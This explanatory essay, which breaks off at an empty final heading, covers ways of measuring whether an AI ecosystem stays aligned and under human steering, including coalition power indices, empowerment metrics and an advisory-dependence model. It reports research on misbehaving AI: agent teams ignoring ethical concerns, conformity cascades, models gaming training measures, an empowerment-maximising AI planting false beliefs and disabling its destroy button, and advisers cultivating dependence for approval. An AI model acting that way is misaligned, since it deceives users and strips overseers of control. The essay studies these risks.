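# How to measure whether an AI ecosystem is aligned: human influence, collective correction, diversity and resilience

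## What it means for an AI ecosystem to be aligned, and what a measure of it must do

An AI ecosystem is the set of AI systems, people and institutions that affect one another in a society or sector. In consumer lending, for example, it includes the models that screen borrowers, the companies that supply those models, the bank staff who work with them, the borrowers and the regulators. Ecosystem-level alignment is the degree to which the ecosystem's outcomes follow human interests and remain open to human steering. Nobody can observe this directly, so tracking it requires choosing an observable proxy and judging how far to trust it.

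The idea of an aligned AI ecosystem grew out of work on AI alignment, which usually means getting a single AI system to behave as people intend. Developers pursue this mainly through training, in which people, or other models applying written principles, rate a model's answers, and the model is adjusted to give answers that rate better. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) uses the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of what a model could be aligned with, which includes instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. Instructions are fairly easy to check against, but values differ between people and change over time, partly because of AI. Training also relies on imperfect measures of what developers want, and a model can learn to score well on those measures while doing something else.

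Even if developers overcome all this and every system in a sector does what its operator wants, the sector can still end up in a state that nobody chose, for example through competition. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose their influence over society without any sudden AI takeover. They expect firms that keep strict human oversight to lose ground to firms that hand decisions over to faster systems. Every manager might prefer that people kept checking the decisions, but a firm that did so alone would be at a disadvantage.

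Institutional incentives can have the same effect. A state that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them productive and represented. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this reason is much weaker when the state depends on taxes from AI profits instead, even if every AI system in the treasury works exactly as specified.

Interaction is the part that researchers can test in a laboratory. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same twelve jobs to a single AI agent and to teams of agents running on the same model. Ten jobs were consultancy briefs based on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies, and two were software projects. With Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model from the AI company Anthropic, the teams served the client's business goals better but followed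 the principles Anthropic trains the model on less closely. In the consultancy jobs, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale, and still 2.27 points higher when the researchers excluded every refusal. The transcripts suggest two reasons for the gap. A manager agent split the job into narrow pieces, and ethical limits that it had not written into a piece dropped out of the work. When one agent raised a concern, others ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it.

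The gap did not appear in every model and task. With the successor model, Opus 4.5, it almost vanished in the consultancy jobs (from 0.483 to 0.045 on a scale of 0 to 1) and in a task about treating hospital patients, but it did not shrink in a task about recommending news. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap in the OpenAI models they tried. A well-aligned model therefore sometimes makes a well-aligned team, but one has to test the team to know whether it has.

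*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports a starker effect across nine language models. Agents gave up their default opinions to follow the majority, until whole populations settled on the opposite position and stayed there. A small number of hostile agents could permanently change a population's position. In this experiment, "aligned" means only that an agent follows its own default opinion, so the result is evidence about how opinions shift in groups of agents, not direct evidence about human interests.

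### The term and the missing reference point

In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues called for basic research into what they termed "ecosystem alignment": how to maintain human values and agency in systems that combine people and machines. They consider a society or a machine aligned to the degree that it satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively. They think that economies, states and cultures do this fairly well at present. People deliberately influence these systems by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also stay aligned without anyone intending it, because they have always needed human labour and thought to run. AI could remove that need without anyone deciding that it should.

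*Institutional AI* (2026) defines "system-level alignment" as the study of how roles, incentives and accountability shape what AI agents do, with the aim that the agents behave as the people who model them prefer. This is narrower, because agents could meet that aim while most of the population lost its influence. "Full-stack alignment" is closer in meaning to ecosystem alignment. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, use it to mean aligning AI systems and institutions together. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) adopt the term in *Positive Alignment*, arguing that aligning the model alone cannot guarantee good outcomes.

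Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for the economy, culture and politics, but concede that for many of these systems "we lack external reference points". A new index can't be checked against a society whose alignment is already known, the way a new thermometer can be checked in melting ice.

This is a good reason to define an ecosystem's alignment by people's ability to steer it as well as by outcomes. People disagree about which outcomes serve their interests, and they revise their views. It is somewhat easier to observe whether they can still change course, and this ability matters more when people are less certain which outcomes to aim for. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) takes a similar view of humanity as a whole, which has no central authority or stated objectives. It treats control at that scale as the collective capacity to set and reset goals.

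In November 2026, Großmann, a researcher at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, put this worry in general terms, arguing that alignment does not compose, meaning that aligned models do not necessarily form an aligned group. If aligning models is supposed to justify releasing them, he argues, they must stay aligned when they interact with other aligned models. If researchers need a separate concept of group alignment, then aligning each model did not guarantee an aligned group. The same problem arises when groups of agents interact with people, institutions and changing incentives, so alignment has to be established again at every level.

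He grants that the experiments behind this, including those on AI teams and on conformity, use different notions of alignment, and that none showed its agents to be perfectly aligned beforehand. His argument therefore concerns whether aligned parts guarantee an aligned whole, not how often they produce a misaligned one. Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology", expect people and institutions to go on mediating its effects. Großmann agrees that they do, but says that institutions themselves adapt to new capabilities and incentives, in ways that can create new risks. The disagreement depends on what happens to particular institutions, so definitions can't settle it, which is a reason to want measurements.

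Großmann warns that if every harmful outcome counts as misalignment after the fact, the claim that a system is misaligned can never be proved wrong. Anyone measuring alignment therefore has to define in advance what counts as misalignment.

### Four candidate criteria

Researchers have come at the problem through four properties, each of which might serve as a criterion:

- **Human influence** is how far people, rather than AI systems, still determine what happens.
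- **Collective correction** is the ability of people and institutions to detect an error, contest it, decide on a remedy and carry it out.
- **Diversity** is how differently the AI systems in an ecosystem behave, above all whether they make the same mistakes.
- **Resilience** is how much an ecosystem goes on doing when many systems fail together, and how fast it recovers the rest.

Human influence, collective correction, diversity and resilience come from separate literatures. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a study for the research institute RAND, derive human influence from social choice theory, the mathematics of collective decisions. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, approach correction through systems safety, the branch of engineering that traces accidents to interactions between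 components. They worry that AI may make organisations and professions worse at noticing mistakes, as well as making its own. Diversity comes from machine learning. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal work to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker individually but lower overall welfare when they all use it. Resilience comes from the supervision of banks and other critical services, where *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) shifts the concern from faults in any one deployment to the risk across a whole population of agents that rely on a common model.

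No agreed standard combines the four criteria. Moon and Boudreaux find no widely accepted metrics even for the loss of human decision-making, and in a survey of AI and cryptography, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the qualities people should want an economy of AI agents to have are still listed as an open research question. Adding the criteria up would not supply a standard. In *Who Can Change Course?*, Tran (2026) objects to a single score for national control over AI because it would hide differences between the things people mean by control. The same objection applies here, since a sector might run on twenty very different models but leave people no say in any decision, and a combined score could hide that.

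### Ten lenders

An invented case makes the criteria easier to compare. Ten lenders judge the same 1,000 loan applicants. Six use model A, three use model B and one uses model C. Of the 10,000 decisions, model A therefore screens 6,000, model B 3,000 and model C 1,000. For simplicity, each model gives the same answer about an applicant to every lender that uses it.

At each lender, a human officer signs every decision but sees only the applications that the model lets through. Refusals therefore go out under the officer's name without the officer having read them.

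Each model does what its lender bought it to do, and no lender has broken a rule. But when model A turns down an applicant, that person loses six of ten chances at a loan at once, and six officers sign refusals without opening the file.

### What a measure has to do

Any measure of such a case should pass three tests. The first is validity, which means the measure has to track the property it is named after. If we count signatures, people made all 10,000 decisions. That count describes the paperwork accurately but is nearly worthless as a measure of human influence.

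With no outside reference point, researchers have to check a measure against other evidence. Shen and colleagues checked their ethics score, which came from an AI grader, by having people rate 74 of the consultancy proposals blind. The rank correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.566, where 1 would mean that people and the grader ranked the proposals in the same order and 0 would mean that their rankings were unrelated. People also rated teams lower than single agents, though by a smaller margin. They gave teams an average of 0.38 and single agents 0.72, while the grader gave 0.42 and 0.85. The raters were crowdworkers, so the check shows only that the grader agrees with lay opinion to this extent. It is still a better check than most proposed measures of whole ecosystems have had, although a set of 74 documents is much easier to judge than a society.

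The second test is resistance to gaming. By Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target tends to stop tracking what it measured. If a regulator rewarded lenders for human signatures, lenders would supply signatures. Because signing takes less effort than reading, people could sign without reading, and the lenders would not have to lie.

A measure that passes the first two tests is still of no use if it fails the third, which is whether anyone has the data to compute it and the power to act on the result. Each lender knows its own model and refusals but can't see from its own records that six of the ten lenders depend on model A. Similarly, *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) says that when real firms in a sector build on a handful of outside models, no single firm can fully observe how closely its failures will coincide with everyone else's. A supervisor could in principle, but when the Financial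 Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, surveyed its members in 2025, few were collecting data on market correlations linked to AI, and their definitions of AI varied widely (*Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, 2025).

Measures, proxies, thresholds and targets are different things. A *measure* gives a property a value by a stated rule. A *proxy* is something countable that stands in for a property nobody can observe directly. A *threshold* is a value at which somebody is supposed to act, and a *target* is a value that somebody is trying to reach. The share of refused applications that an officer has read is a measure when it simply describes lenders, and in the example its value is zero. It becomes a proxy when it is used as evidence of human influence. That evidence is open to doubt, since an officer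 may read a file and defer to the model anyway. If the supervisor steps in whenever the share falls below 20 percent, that figure is a threshold. Moon and Boudreaux suggest something similar when they ask policymakers to consider minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes decisions. If lenders earn a reward for reaching 90 percent, that figure is a target, and lenders have a reason to have officers open each file for two seconds. Thresholds also become targets, because a lender at 19 percent will aim for 21.

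### What counts as inside

All of this assumes somebody has settled which systems, people and decisions belong to the ecosystem. In the lending case, all three are debatable.

The lenders appear to use three models, but if the suppliers of A and B both built on the same underlying model, nine lenders out of ten depend on it, and the number of independent systems drops to two. The choice of cases matters as much as the choice of systems. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that any claim that models agree too much depends on which models and cases a researcher measures. If 900 of the 1,000 applicants are easy to judge, three competent models will agree on nearly all of them but may hardly agree at all on the other 100, so a researcher could correctly report high or low agreement depending on which applicants they included.

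A measure must also specify which people count as part of the ecosystem. The engineers who set the cut-off in model A shape 6,000 decisions. Counting them as insiders raises the human share of influence, but it also concentrates most of that share in one office. Someone who never applied for a loan because she expected a refusal appears in no lender's records, though the ecosystem has affected her.

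The human share of decisions is 100 percent if a decision means a signature and zero if it means the first screening. The officers do choose among the applications that get through, so an analyst who looked only at those files would see humans exercising judgement and miss that they had no part in the first screening.

Drawing a wider boundary around the ecosystem captures more of what matters but makes the data harder to get. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) locates systemic risk at several levels, including models that fail together, models inside large platforms, and models inside institutions such as finance or law enforcement. A measure that covers only one level can miss problems that have moved to another. In a national example from Kulveit and colleagues, AI displaces workers and the state replaces their lost income. The economy then looks better aligned with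 what people need, but citizens depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. A measure of household income alone would show the improvement and miss this dependence.

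## Two definitions of human influence: deciding outcomes and reaching goals

At the ten lenders, officers sign every decision but never see the applications that the models refuse. How much influence they have depends on the definition, and researchers have worked out two that are precise enough to calculate with. Under the first, people have influence if they can decide what a group or institution does. Under the second, they have influence if they could achieve a wide range of goals they might have. People can have one kind of influence without the other. For example, a village council with no money can decide every question on its agenda and still achieve very little. A pampered child gets nearly everything they want, even though other people make the decisions.

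### Decisive coalitions

In social choice theory, a decisive coalition is a group that gets its way whenever all its members agree, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if removing any one member would make it no longer decisive. On a five-member committee that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition. Any four are also decisive, but not minimal, because the other three would still be decisive if one left.

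The economist Kenneth Arrow used decisive coalitions to prove the best-known theorem in social choice theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains his result that no method of combining two or more people's preferences over three or more options can satisfy five plausible axioms. The proof starts with the whole electorate, which gets its way when everyone agrees. It then shows that, under the other axioms, every decisive coalition of two or more people contains a smaller decisive coalition. Repeating this step leads to a single voter who decides every outcome.

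Moon and Boudreaux apply the same idea to groups that include AI systems. Their model, published in April 2026, tracks which groups can settle a question (the "decisive coalitions"), how few members such a group needs, and whether those members are people or AIs.

In a committee of three people who decide by majority, any two can settle a question, so there are three minimal coalitions, all human. If two AI systems also get votes, a decision takes three votes and there are ten minimal coalitions. One consists of the three humans, six of two humans and an AI, and three of one human and both AIs. All three people keep their seats, but only one of the ten coalitions has no AI in it. Moon and Boudreaux call this route to lost influence *AI enfranchisement*.

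If AIs then replace two of the humans, the committee has one human and four AIs. There are still ten minimal coalitions, but four of them consist only of AIs and none is all human. The removal of people from decisions is called *human disenfranchisement*. The size of a minimal coalition is a poor measure of how much influence people have lost. It rose from two to three when the AIs joined, which would suggest that power had become more widely shared, and it stayed at three when AIs replaced people.

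In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not recover from this state: the AIs in control would have to agree to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to take it, and removing AIs from so many institutions would be costly and complicated. Whether the formal condition is alarming depends on who belongs to the coalition. A jury that must be unanimous also has exactly one minimal coalition, but it is the whole jury, so every juror can block a verdict.

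### Pivotal votes

Lists of coalitions quickly become unmanageable, since a committee of 21 has 352,716 minimal ones. The Banzhaf index reduces them to one number per member. Lionel Penrose devised it in 1946, and John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965. A member is pivotal in a vote if the result would change when that member switched sides. A member's index is their share of all the pivotal cases, counted across every way the members could vote.

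With three humans and two AIs, each member is pivotal when the other four split two against two, which happens in 6 of the 16 ways those four can vote. That makes 30 pivotal votes across the five members. The humans have 18 of them, so the index gives them 60 percent of the influence, the same as their share of the members.

This no longer holds if both AIs run on the same model and always vote together. They then act as one member with two votes, which is pivotal whenever the humans disagree, in 6 of the 8 ways the humans can vote. A human is pivotal only when the other two humans both vote against the AIs, in 2 cases out of 8. The three humans now have 6 pivotal votes between them and the AIs also have 6, so the human share of pivotal votes falls to 50 percent.

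| Committee, deciding by majority | Minimal coalitions | All human | All AI | Human share of pivotal votes | How often one human is pivotal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 humans | 3 | 3 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 humans, 2 independent AIs | 10 | 1 | 0 | 60% | 37.5% |
| 3 humans, 2 AIs on one model | 4 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 human, 4 independent AIs | 10 | 0 | 4 | 20% | 37.5% |
| 1 human, 4 AIs on one model | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 0% |

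In the last row, the four copies win every vote without the human. They are the only minimal coalition, so this committee has reached the end state. Its seats are divided as in the row above, and the only difference is that all four AIs come from one supplier.

In the rows with three humans and two AIs, the proportion of minimal coalitions that are all human rises from one in ten to one in four when the AIs merge into a block, even though the humans lose power. That proportion is therefore a misleading measure of human influence.

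Critics have long attacked the index's assumption that members vote like independent coin tosses. Real members have habits and allies. Two AIs that always vote together are an extreme case, and two different models trained on similar data would fall somewhere between that and voting independently. The index therefore describes the power that the rules give each member, but not how members use it. Boudreaux told RAND that the team is now developing "agency audits" to assess how new models affect human decision-making in practice.

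### The power of the shortlist

Moon and Boudreaux's third route is *agenda control*, in which an AI has no vote but shapes which options the voters see. Suppose an AI cuts forty bids to three before the committee of three humans chooses a supplier. The AI has rejected 37 bids, but the top row of the table stays the same, because all the minimal coalitions are still human and people still cast every pivotal vote. Agenda control wouldn't change the other rows either, because all the figures describe the vote and the AI acts before it.

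The AI may not have to remove anything to choose the result, because setting the order of the votes can be enough. Suppose one of the three humans prefers A to B to C, another prefers B to C to A, and the last prefers C to A to B. Then a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. If the committee votes on two options first and then votes between the winner and the third, the third option always wins, provided everyone votes sincerely.

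Boudreaux considers agenda control the most subtle of the routes, and practically invisible, because people do not know about options they never saw. The lending officers, for example, never see any of the refused applicants.

One fix is to count the model's screening as a vote. A borrower at one of the ten lenders gets a loan only if both the model and the officer say yes. Each is pivotal whenever the other says yes, so the index gives them 50 percent each. This is more believable than the 100 percent the officer gets if only signatures count. If an AI must shortlist an option before a majority of three humans can approve it, the AI has 40 percent of the pivotal votes and the three humans together have 60 percent.

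This works only if the analyst knows that the screening takes place. It also relies on the coin-toss assumption, so an officer who signs whatever reaches her still has an index of 50 percent, although she never changes an outcome.

### Power as the ability to reach goals

The other definition is based on what people could achieve. Philosophers have long described power as the ability to reach a range of goals, and *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turns this idea into a formula called POWER. The formula was developed to study whether AI agents would tend to seek power, but it can also be applied to people.

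It describes an agent in a simplified world made up of states, in which each action leads to another state. A goal assigns a reward to every state. To find the agent's POWER in state *s*, one takes a goal, works out the most reward the agent could collect from *s*, and averages the answer over many possible goals:

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals of [best total reward from *s* − reward for being in *s*]

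The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts the reward for the starting state because the agent had no control over where it started. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step.

Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end can only collect that state's reward, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent that can also move to one other state and stay there will pick the better of the two, so its POWER is 2/3. With a choice of three such states, POWER is 3/4, and with *n* states it is *n*/(*n* + 1). States where the agent can't stay add less. If the agent must return immediately from the other state each time, its POWER is only about 0.58, even if it is very patient.

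These examples show one weakness of the measure, since the dead end offers no choice and still scores 1/2. It would score 0.95 if rewards ranged from 0.9 to 1. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, argues that a measure of power should track people's ability to change outcomes, not how good the available outcomes already are.

Another weakness is that POWER depends on which goals are averaged over. As Turner and colleagues point out, if the only goal is to sit in the dead end, the dead end has the most POWER. They prove that, for most ways of assigning rewards, a state with more options scores at least as high as one with fewer, but anyone applying the formula to a society would still have to decide which goals count and by how much. The formula also assumes that the agent always finds the best course of action, which people don't always do.

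### A measure of human power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, designed a metric specifically for human power. They want AI systems to preserve and increase that power, so a system must be able to calculate the metric. It starts from a person's chance of reaching each possible goal, discounted for delay. This chance, *C*, is 1 if the goal already holds. *C* depends on a model of how people really behave, including their mistakes and their expectations of others.

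A person's individual power, *I*, combines these chances over all possible goals:

*I* = log₂(*C*₁^ζ + *C*₂^ζ + …)

The unit is the bit, and one bit is the power to choose between two outcomes at will. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours goals that people can reach reliably, and Heitzig and Potham argue for setting it to 2. With ζ = 2, someone who can bring about any of eight outcomes has 3 bits. If the same outcome happens whatever they do, they have 0 bits. If all eight outcomes are equally likely whatever they do, they have −3 bits. Heitzig and Potham read this as the mirror image of full control, because the outcome depends entirely on chance.

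The next step combines individuals into a figure for the population:

*P* = −log₂(2^(−ξ*I*₁) + 2^(−ξ*I*₂) + …)

This gives the most weight to people with the least power, and a person's weight approaches zero as their power grows without limit. The parameter ξ sets how strong the effect is. At ξ = 2, if one person loses their only bit, no gain, however large, to three others who also had one bit can make up for it. Heitzig and Potham concede that this may look extreme, but defend it as a kind of minimum individual right.

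Finally, they add up *P* over time and average over possible futures:

*L* = −log₂ of the expected value of (2^(−η*P*₀) + γ × 2^(−η*P*₁) + γ² × 2^(−η*P*₂) + …)^ρ

*P*₀ is the population's power now, *P*₁ its power one step later, and so on. The parameter η penalises uneven power over time, ρ penalises uncertainty, and γ again discounts the future. With η and ρ both at 1 and no discounting, two periods at 2 bits each give an *L* of 1. One period at 4 bits followed by one at 0 has the same average but gives an *L* of −0.09. Steady, moderate power therefore scores better than high power that falls to zero.

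Heitzig and Potham have so far analysed only small model worlds, and they leave methods for estimating the metric in large ones to later work. A real application would need a list of possible goals, and the list can distort the result. For example, someone who can choose between tea and coffee has 1 bit, but the same person with the same drinks available has 4 bits if an analyst lists the coffee as fifteen blends. Heitzig and Potham suggest counting every state of the modelled world as a goal, which avoids a separate list, but then the result depends on how finely the model divides up the world.

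They also predict that an AI maximising the metric would behave in some ways that fit badly with the idea of human steering. It might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them coordinate. In most of the cases they analysed, it would let people pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because people who rely on it would lose power for good if it were destroyed. People could therefore have high power on this metric and still be unable to get rid of the AI that gives them that power.

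### What an adviser can take away

Both POWER and the human-power metric describe what people can do from their current situation. Oberman asks how much they lose through a relationship with an AI that can only give advice. In his model, people ignore the advice less and less, although the freedom to ignore it is what makes such a system seem safe. Each round, a person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Messages that flatter the person or build dependence raise ε, which falls again when those messages stop.

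He defines a person's power as what they can guarantee, meaning the best result they could secure by their own choices even if the adviser sent the worst possible messages. He judges results by the goals the person had at the start, so there is no need to average over imaginary ones. The loss of power then has three parts:

disempowerment = displacement + channel loss − credit for a helpful adviser

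*Displacement* is how much worse the person would now do alone than they could have done alone at the beginning, which reflects the effect of past advice on their situation. *Channel loss* is the gap between what they could achieve alone from their current situation and what they can still guarantee, given how often they follow advice. The *credit* is how much better things go with the actual adviser than with the worst possible one.

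Someone managing their savings could once have reached 100 alone. After years of advice, they have sold assets they can't buy back and could now reach only 90 alone, so displacement is 10. They follow the adviser so often that bad enough advice would leave them at 60, so the channel loss is 30. The actual adviser is good, and they are on course for 95, which gives a credit of 35. The index is 10 + 30 − 35 = 5, the difference between the 100 they could once have reached and the 95 they are on course for.

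Oberman's central result is that a person's reliance on an adviser can grow in a way that serves the adviser's objective. In one of his examples, the adviser maximises approval, and users approve more of an adviser they already rely on. A message that builds dependence slightly lowers approval now and closes one percent of the remaining gap to total reliance. If each conversation starts afresh, building dependence raises total approval only when conversations can last at least 16 rounds. In a relationship with no end date, his formulas have the adviser build dependence for 64 rounds. A measurement at launch would have found zero reliance, but by the end of those rounds the person follows the adviser's advice 47 percent of the time.

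The index leaves out some important losses. It always compares people with their original, unaided selves, although unaided skill fades with disuse. It also does not cover advice that changes what people want. Oberman says his guarantees apply to one relationship at a time, not to a whole system, so measuring an AI ecosystem would need a further step that nobody has supplied.

### Three hard cases

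The post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* offers a test in which an AI hands someone a remote control for the whole universe, with unlabeled buttons. That person has gained very little power. Measures of decisiveness fail this test because the holder of the remote decides everything, which makes the human share 100 percent. POWER also fails. With eight buttons that lead to eight different worlds, it is 8/9 with or without labels, because POWER is calculated as if the agent already knows the best button to press.

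Heitzig and Potham's metric handles the case much better. It gives the holder 3 bits if the buttons are labelled and −3 if they aren't, because the holder can then only press at random. The metric also allows for labelled remotes that are too complicated, because Heitzig and Potham model a person who makes mistakes and chooses worse from longer menus. At one plausible level of error, 19 labelled buttons give about 2.4 bits and 100 give 1.5. However, labels bring back the problem of the shortlist. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, the AI decides what each button will do and writes the labels, so the person chooses freely from a menu that the AI composed.

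A rich, well-served population that decides nothing is harder to classify. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, would call it permanently disempowered if it had lost all real influence over civilisation's long-term course and had no realistic way to regain it, even if its people were alive and prosperous. A commenter on the remote-control post gives the same case from Iain Banks's Culture novels, where the human characters live in luxury but have no power over the machine Minds, and asks whether they are empowered, or pets, or both.

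When an AI makes all political decisions, coalition measures put human influence at zero. The human-power metric still gives 10 bits to a person who can choose among 1,024 ways of life, and losing political influence can even raise a person's total. Suppose a large democracy votes between two policies. One citizen's ballot hardly matters, so each policy has about a 50 percent chance whichever one they support. The metric squares the two probabilities and adds them, which gives one half, and the base-2 logarithm of one half is −1, so the vote contributes −1 bit. If an AI always imposes the same policy instead, one outcome is certain and the other impossible, so the contribution is 0 and each citizen's measured power rises by one bit.

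This is because the metric measures each person's power separately, while citizens in a democracy hold power jointly. Together, the citizens can bring about either policy, which gives them 1 bit of power, and under the AI they have none. Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that one could define group power this way, but they do not develop the idea. For measuring an ecosystem, this seems to me the most important gap in the approach.

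Oberman's index can also give a reassuring total. If the AI serves people's original goals better than they could have alone, the credit exceeds the losses and the disempowerment score is negative. The channel loss would still be very large, because people who follow the AI in everything can guarantee almost nothing without its cooperation. This is a good reason to publish the three terms separately.

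Finally, suppose AI raises everyone's power but raises a few people's far more. Eight people start with 3 bits each, and AI raises seven of them to 4 bits (a choice among 16 outcomes) and the eighth to 20 bits (a choice among about a million). With ξ at 1, the population's power *P* rises from 0 to 1.19 bits. If the eighth person had also stopped at 4 bits, *P* would have risen to 1 bit. The eighth person's extra 16 bits therefore add only 0.19 bits to *P*, and the metric does not count them as a threat to anyone.

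A person who can bring about a million outcomes may be able to block some of the sixteen outcomes that others are counting on. The metric accounts for other people's behaviour only as an average over the goals they might have, and Heitzig and Potham say they did not study people's ability to affect one another's power.

The human share of decisions doesn't help here either, because everyone involved is human, so one has to look at individual members. When Banzhaf analysed the board of Nassau County, New York, its six members had 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes, and a majority required 16. By his calculation, the three members with the most votes each had a third of the power. None of the other three could ever change a result.

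### A share or a level

Several of these disagreements depend on whether influence means people's share relative to AI systems or their level in absolute terms. In the committee with three humans and two independent AIs, each human is pivotal 37.5 percent of the time. The remaining human is pivotal just as often in the committee with one human and four independent AIs. That person's level of influence is the same, but the human share has dropped from 60 percent to 20 percent.

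There is a good case for measuring levels of human influence rather than shares. Boudreaux told RAND that in many ways his own agency has grown with AI, because he can now build apps and simulations that he never thought he could. The AI does most of that work, so his share of it is small. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* observes that people who use AI to write all their code are not necessarily disempowered, so figures for AI use alone can't show whether people are losing influence. Shares also depend on how one counts AIs, which are easy to copy.

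Levels are the natural measure when one person can succeed without preventing others from succeeding, as with writing software or learning a language. They work less well for laws, wars and land use, where only one outcome can hold. Human influence over such decisions depends on how much power people have compared with anyone who might oppose them, so a measure of it should include a share as well as a level.

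Researchers also disagree about whether power matters when nobody uses it. Heitzig and Potham note that an AI trying to increase human power might gain even more for itself, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. They say it is debatable whether this is a problem if human power grows too. Oberman measures a person's power against anything the adviser could do, even if the adviser never does it. He takes this from the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that a servant is not free even if the master is kind.

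Oberman's view seems closer to what one needs to measure, because ecosystem-level alignment means that people can still steer as well as that outcomes are good. Heitzig and Potham's view would be enough if alignment meant only good outcomes, but people can lose power within a year if it depends on an AI's continued goodwill.

If people can do everything they could do before and something more, their level rises on every reasonable measure, so there is no need to choose between measures. By contrast, Oberman compares a wealthy person who cannot leave the house with a poor one who can go anywhere. Each can do things the other can't, so any ranking has to weigh money against movement. Very few real changes in a society only add options, but it is worth checking for this before arguing about weights.

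### Whose influence counts as human

Measuring the human share of influence also requires deciding what counts as human influence. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats it as disempowerment when humans "or human-endorsed values" lose influence over decisions.

The wording of *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* could allow an AI that applies values people have approved to count as a channel for human influence. But Moon and Boudreaux's composition metric counts the same AI only as a non-human member of the coalition.

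Both definitions mismeasure human influence in some cases. If a shareholder tells an AI agent how to vote at a company meeting and can change the instruction at any time, counting that vote as the AI's understates human influence. Now suppose people approve a set of values once, and an AI applies them for the next thirty years even if those people change their minds. Counting the influence of those values as human influence would hide the fact that living people have none.

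A workable rule is to attribute a vote to the person whose change of mind would change it, or to the AI if there is no such person. The agent's vote is the shareholder's because it would change if the shareholder's mind did. After thirty years, nobody's change of mind would affect the decisions, so they are the AI's. The rule also applies to votes that people cast in person. Suppose two members of a five-person committee always follow the same model's advice. The committee looks entirely human, so humans appear to cast 100 percent of the pivotal votes. Under the rule, it is equivalent to three humans and two AIs running on one model, and the human share of pivotal votes is 50 percent.

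## What can be observed of human influence today

Nobody publishes a list of an economy's decisive coalitions or a measure of its citizens' power in bits. Anyone tracking human influence today has to use data that companies and statisticians already collect, such as income, uploads, lines of code and chat logs. Most of these data show how much people use AI, and fewer show whether those people can still get what they want or change course.

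### Indicators for the economy, culture and politics

For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues proposed tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggested tracking the share of widely consumed content that comes mainly from AI, and how common and deep people's relationships with AI are. Their political indicators include the complexity of legislation and the role of AI in courts, policy-making and the security services. A public dashboard, *Tracking AI Influence*, gathers similar metrics.

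Statisticians already measure labour's share of GDP, which Kulveit and colleagues put at around 60 percent in the United States for over a century. A steep fall would be a warning. But income earned by AI goes to the system's owner and is counted as capital income, along with rent on buildings, so Kulveit and colleagues want a separate category for it. Statisticians would then have to decide how much of a law firm's fee to attribute to the software that drafted the contract and how much to the partner who checked it. Even a good figure would not show who controls the money, because it would be the same whether the income went to every citizen's pension fund or to one family.

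AI's share of corporate decisions depends heavily on what counts as a decision. A retailer might let AI place 9,999 stock orders and leave one decision, whether to close a warehouse, to its board. AI then makes 99.99 percent of the decisions, but few people would say it runs the company. The indicator is limited to "major" decisions for this reason, and somebody has to define "major" before counting.

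Unsupervised spending by AI agents is hard to measure because no one party has all the records. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled nearly a million individual actions by AI agents that outside developers had built on Claude. Agents trading cryptocurrency for profit were among the most autonomous, scoring 7.7 out of 10, but Anthropic could not tell whether any of the trades went through. An exchange knows which trades went through but may not know whether a person or an agent ordered them. Even with both sets of records, the amount spent unsupervised would be a poor measure of human influence. An agent spending alone may be keeping to limits its owner set that morning, while a manager who approves every purchase may not be reading the requests.

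In politics, anyone can count the words and cross-references in published laws as a rough proxy for whether people can understand them. Tax codes grew long without AI, so a high count doesn't necessarily reflect AI's influence, and citizens can now ask a chatbot to explain long laws. A two-line law that handed benefit decisions to an AI system would count as simple by this measure, even if claimants had no way to find out how the system decides.

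AI's role in making policy often leaves no trace in the final text. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) points to signs that members of the UK's House of Commons use AI to help write speeches. Even a complete count of these speeches would not show whether the AI supplied the wording or the position. Kulveit and colleagues worry about politicians who formally make every decision, and cast every recorded vote, but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is.

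### Uploads, plays and listeners

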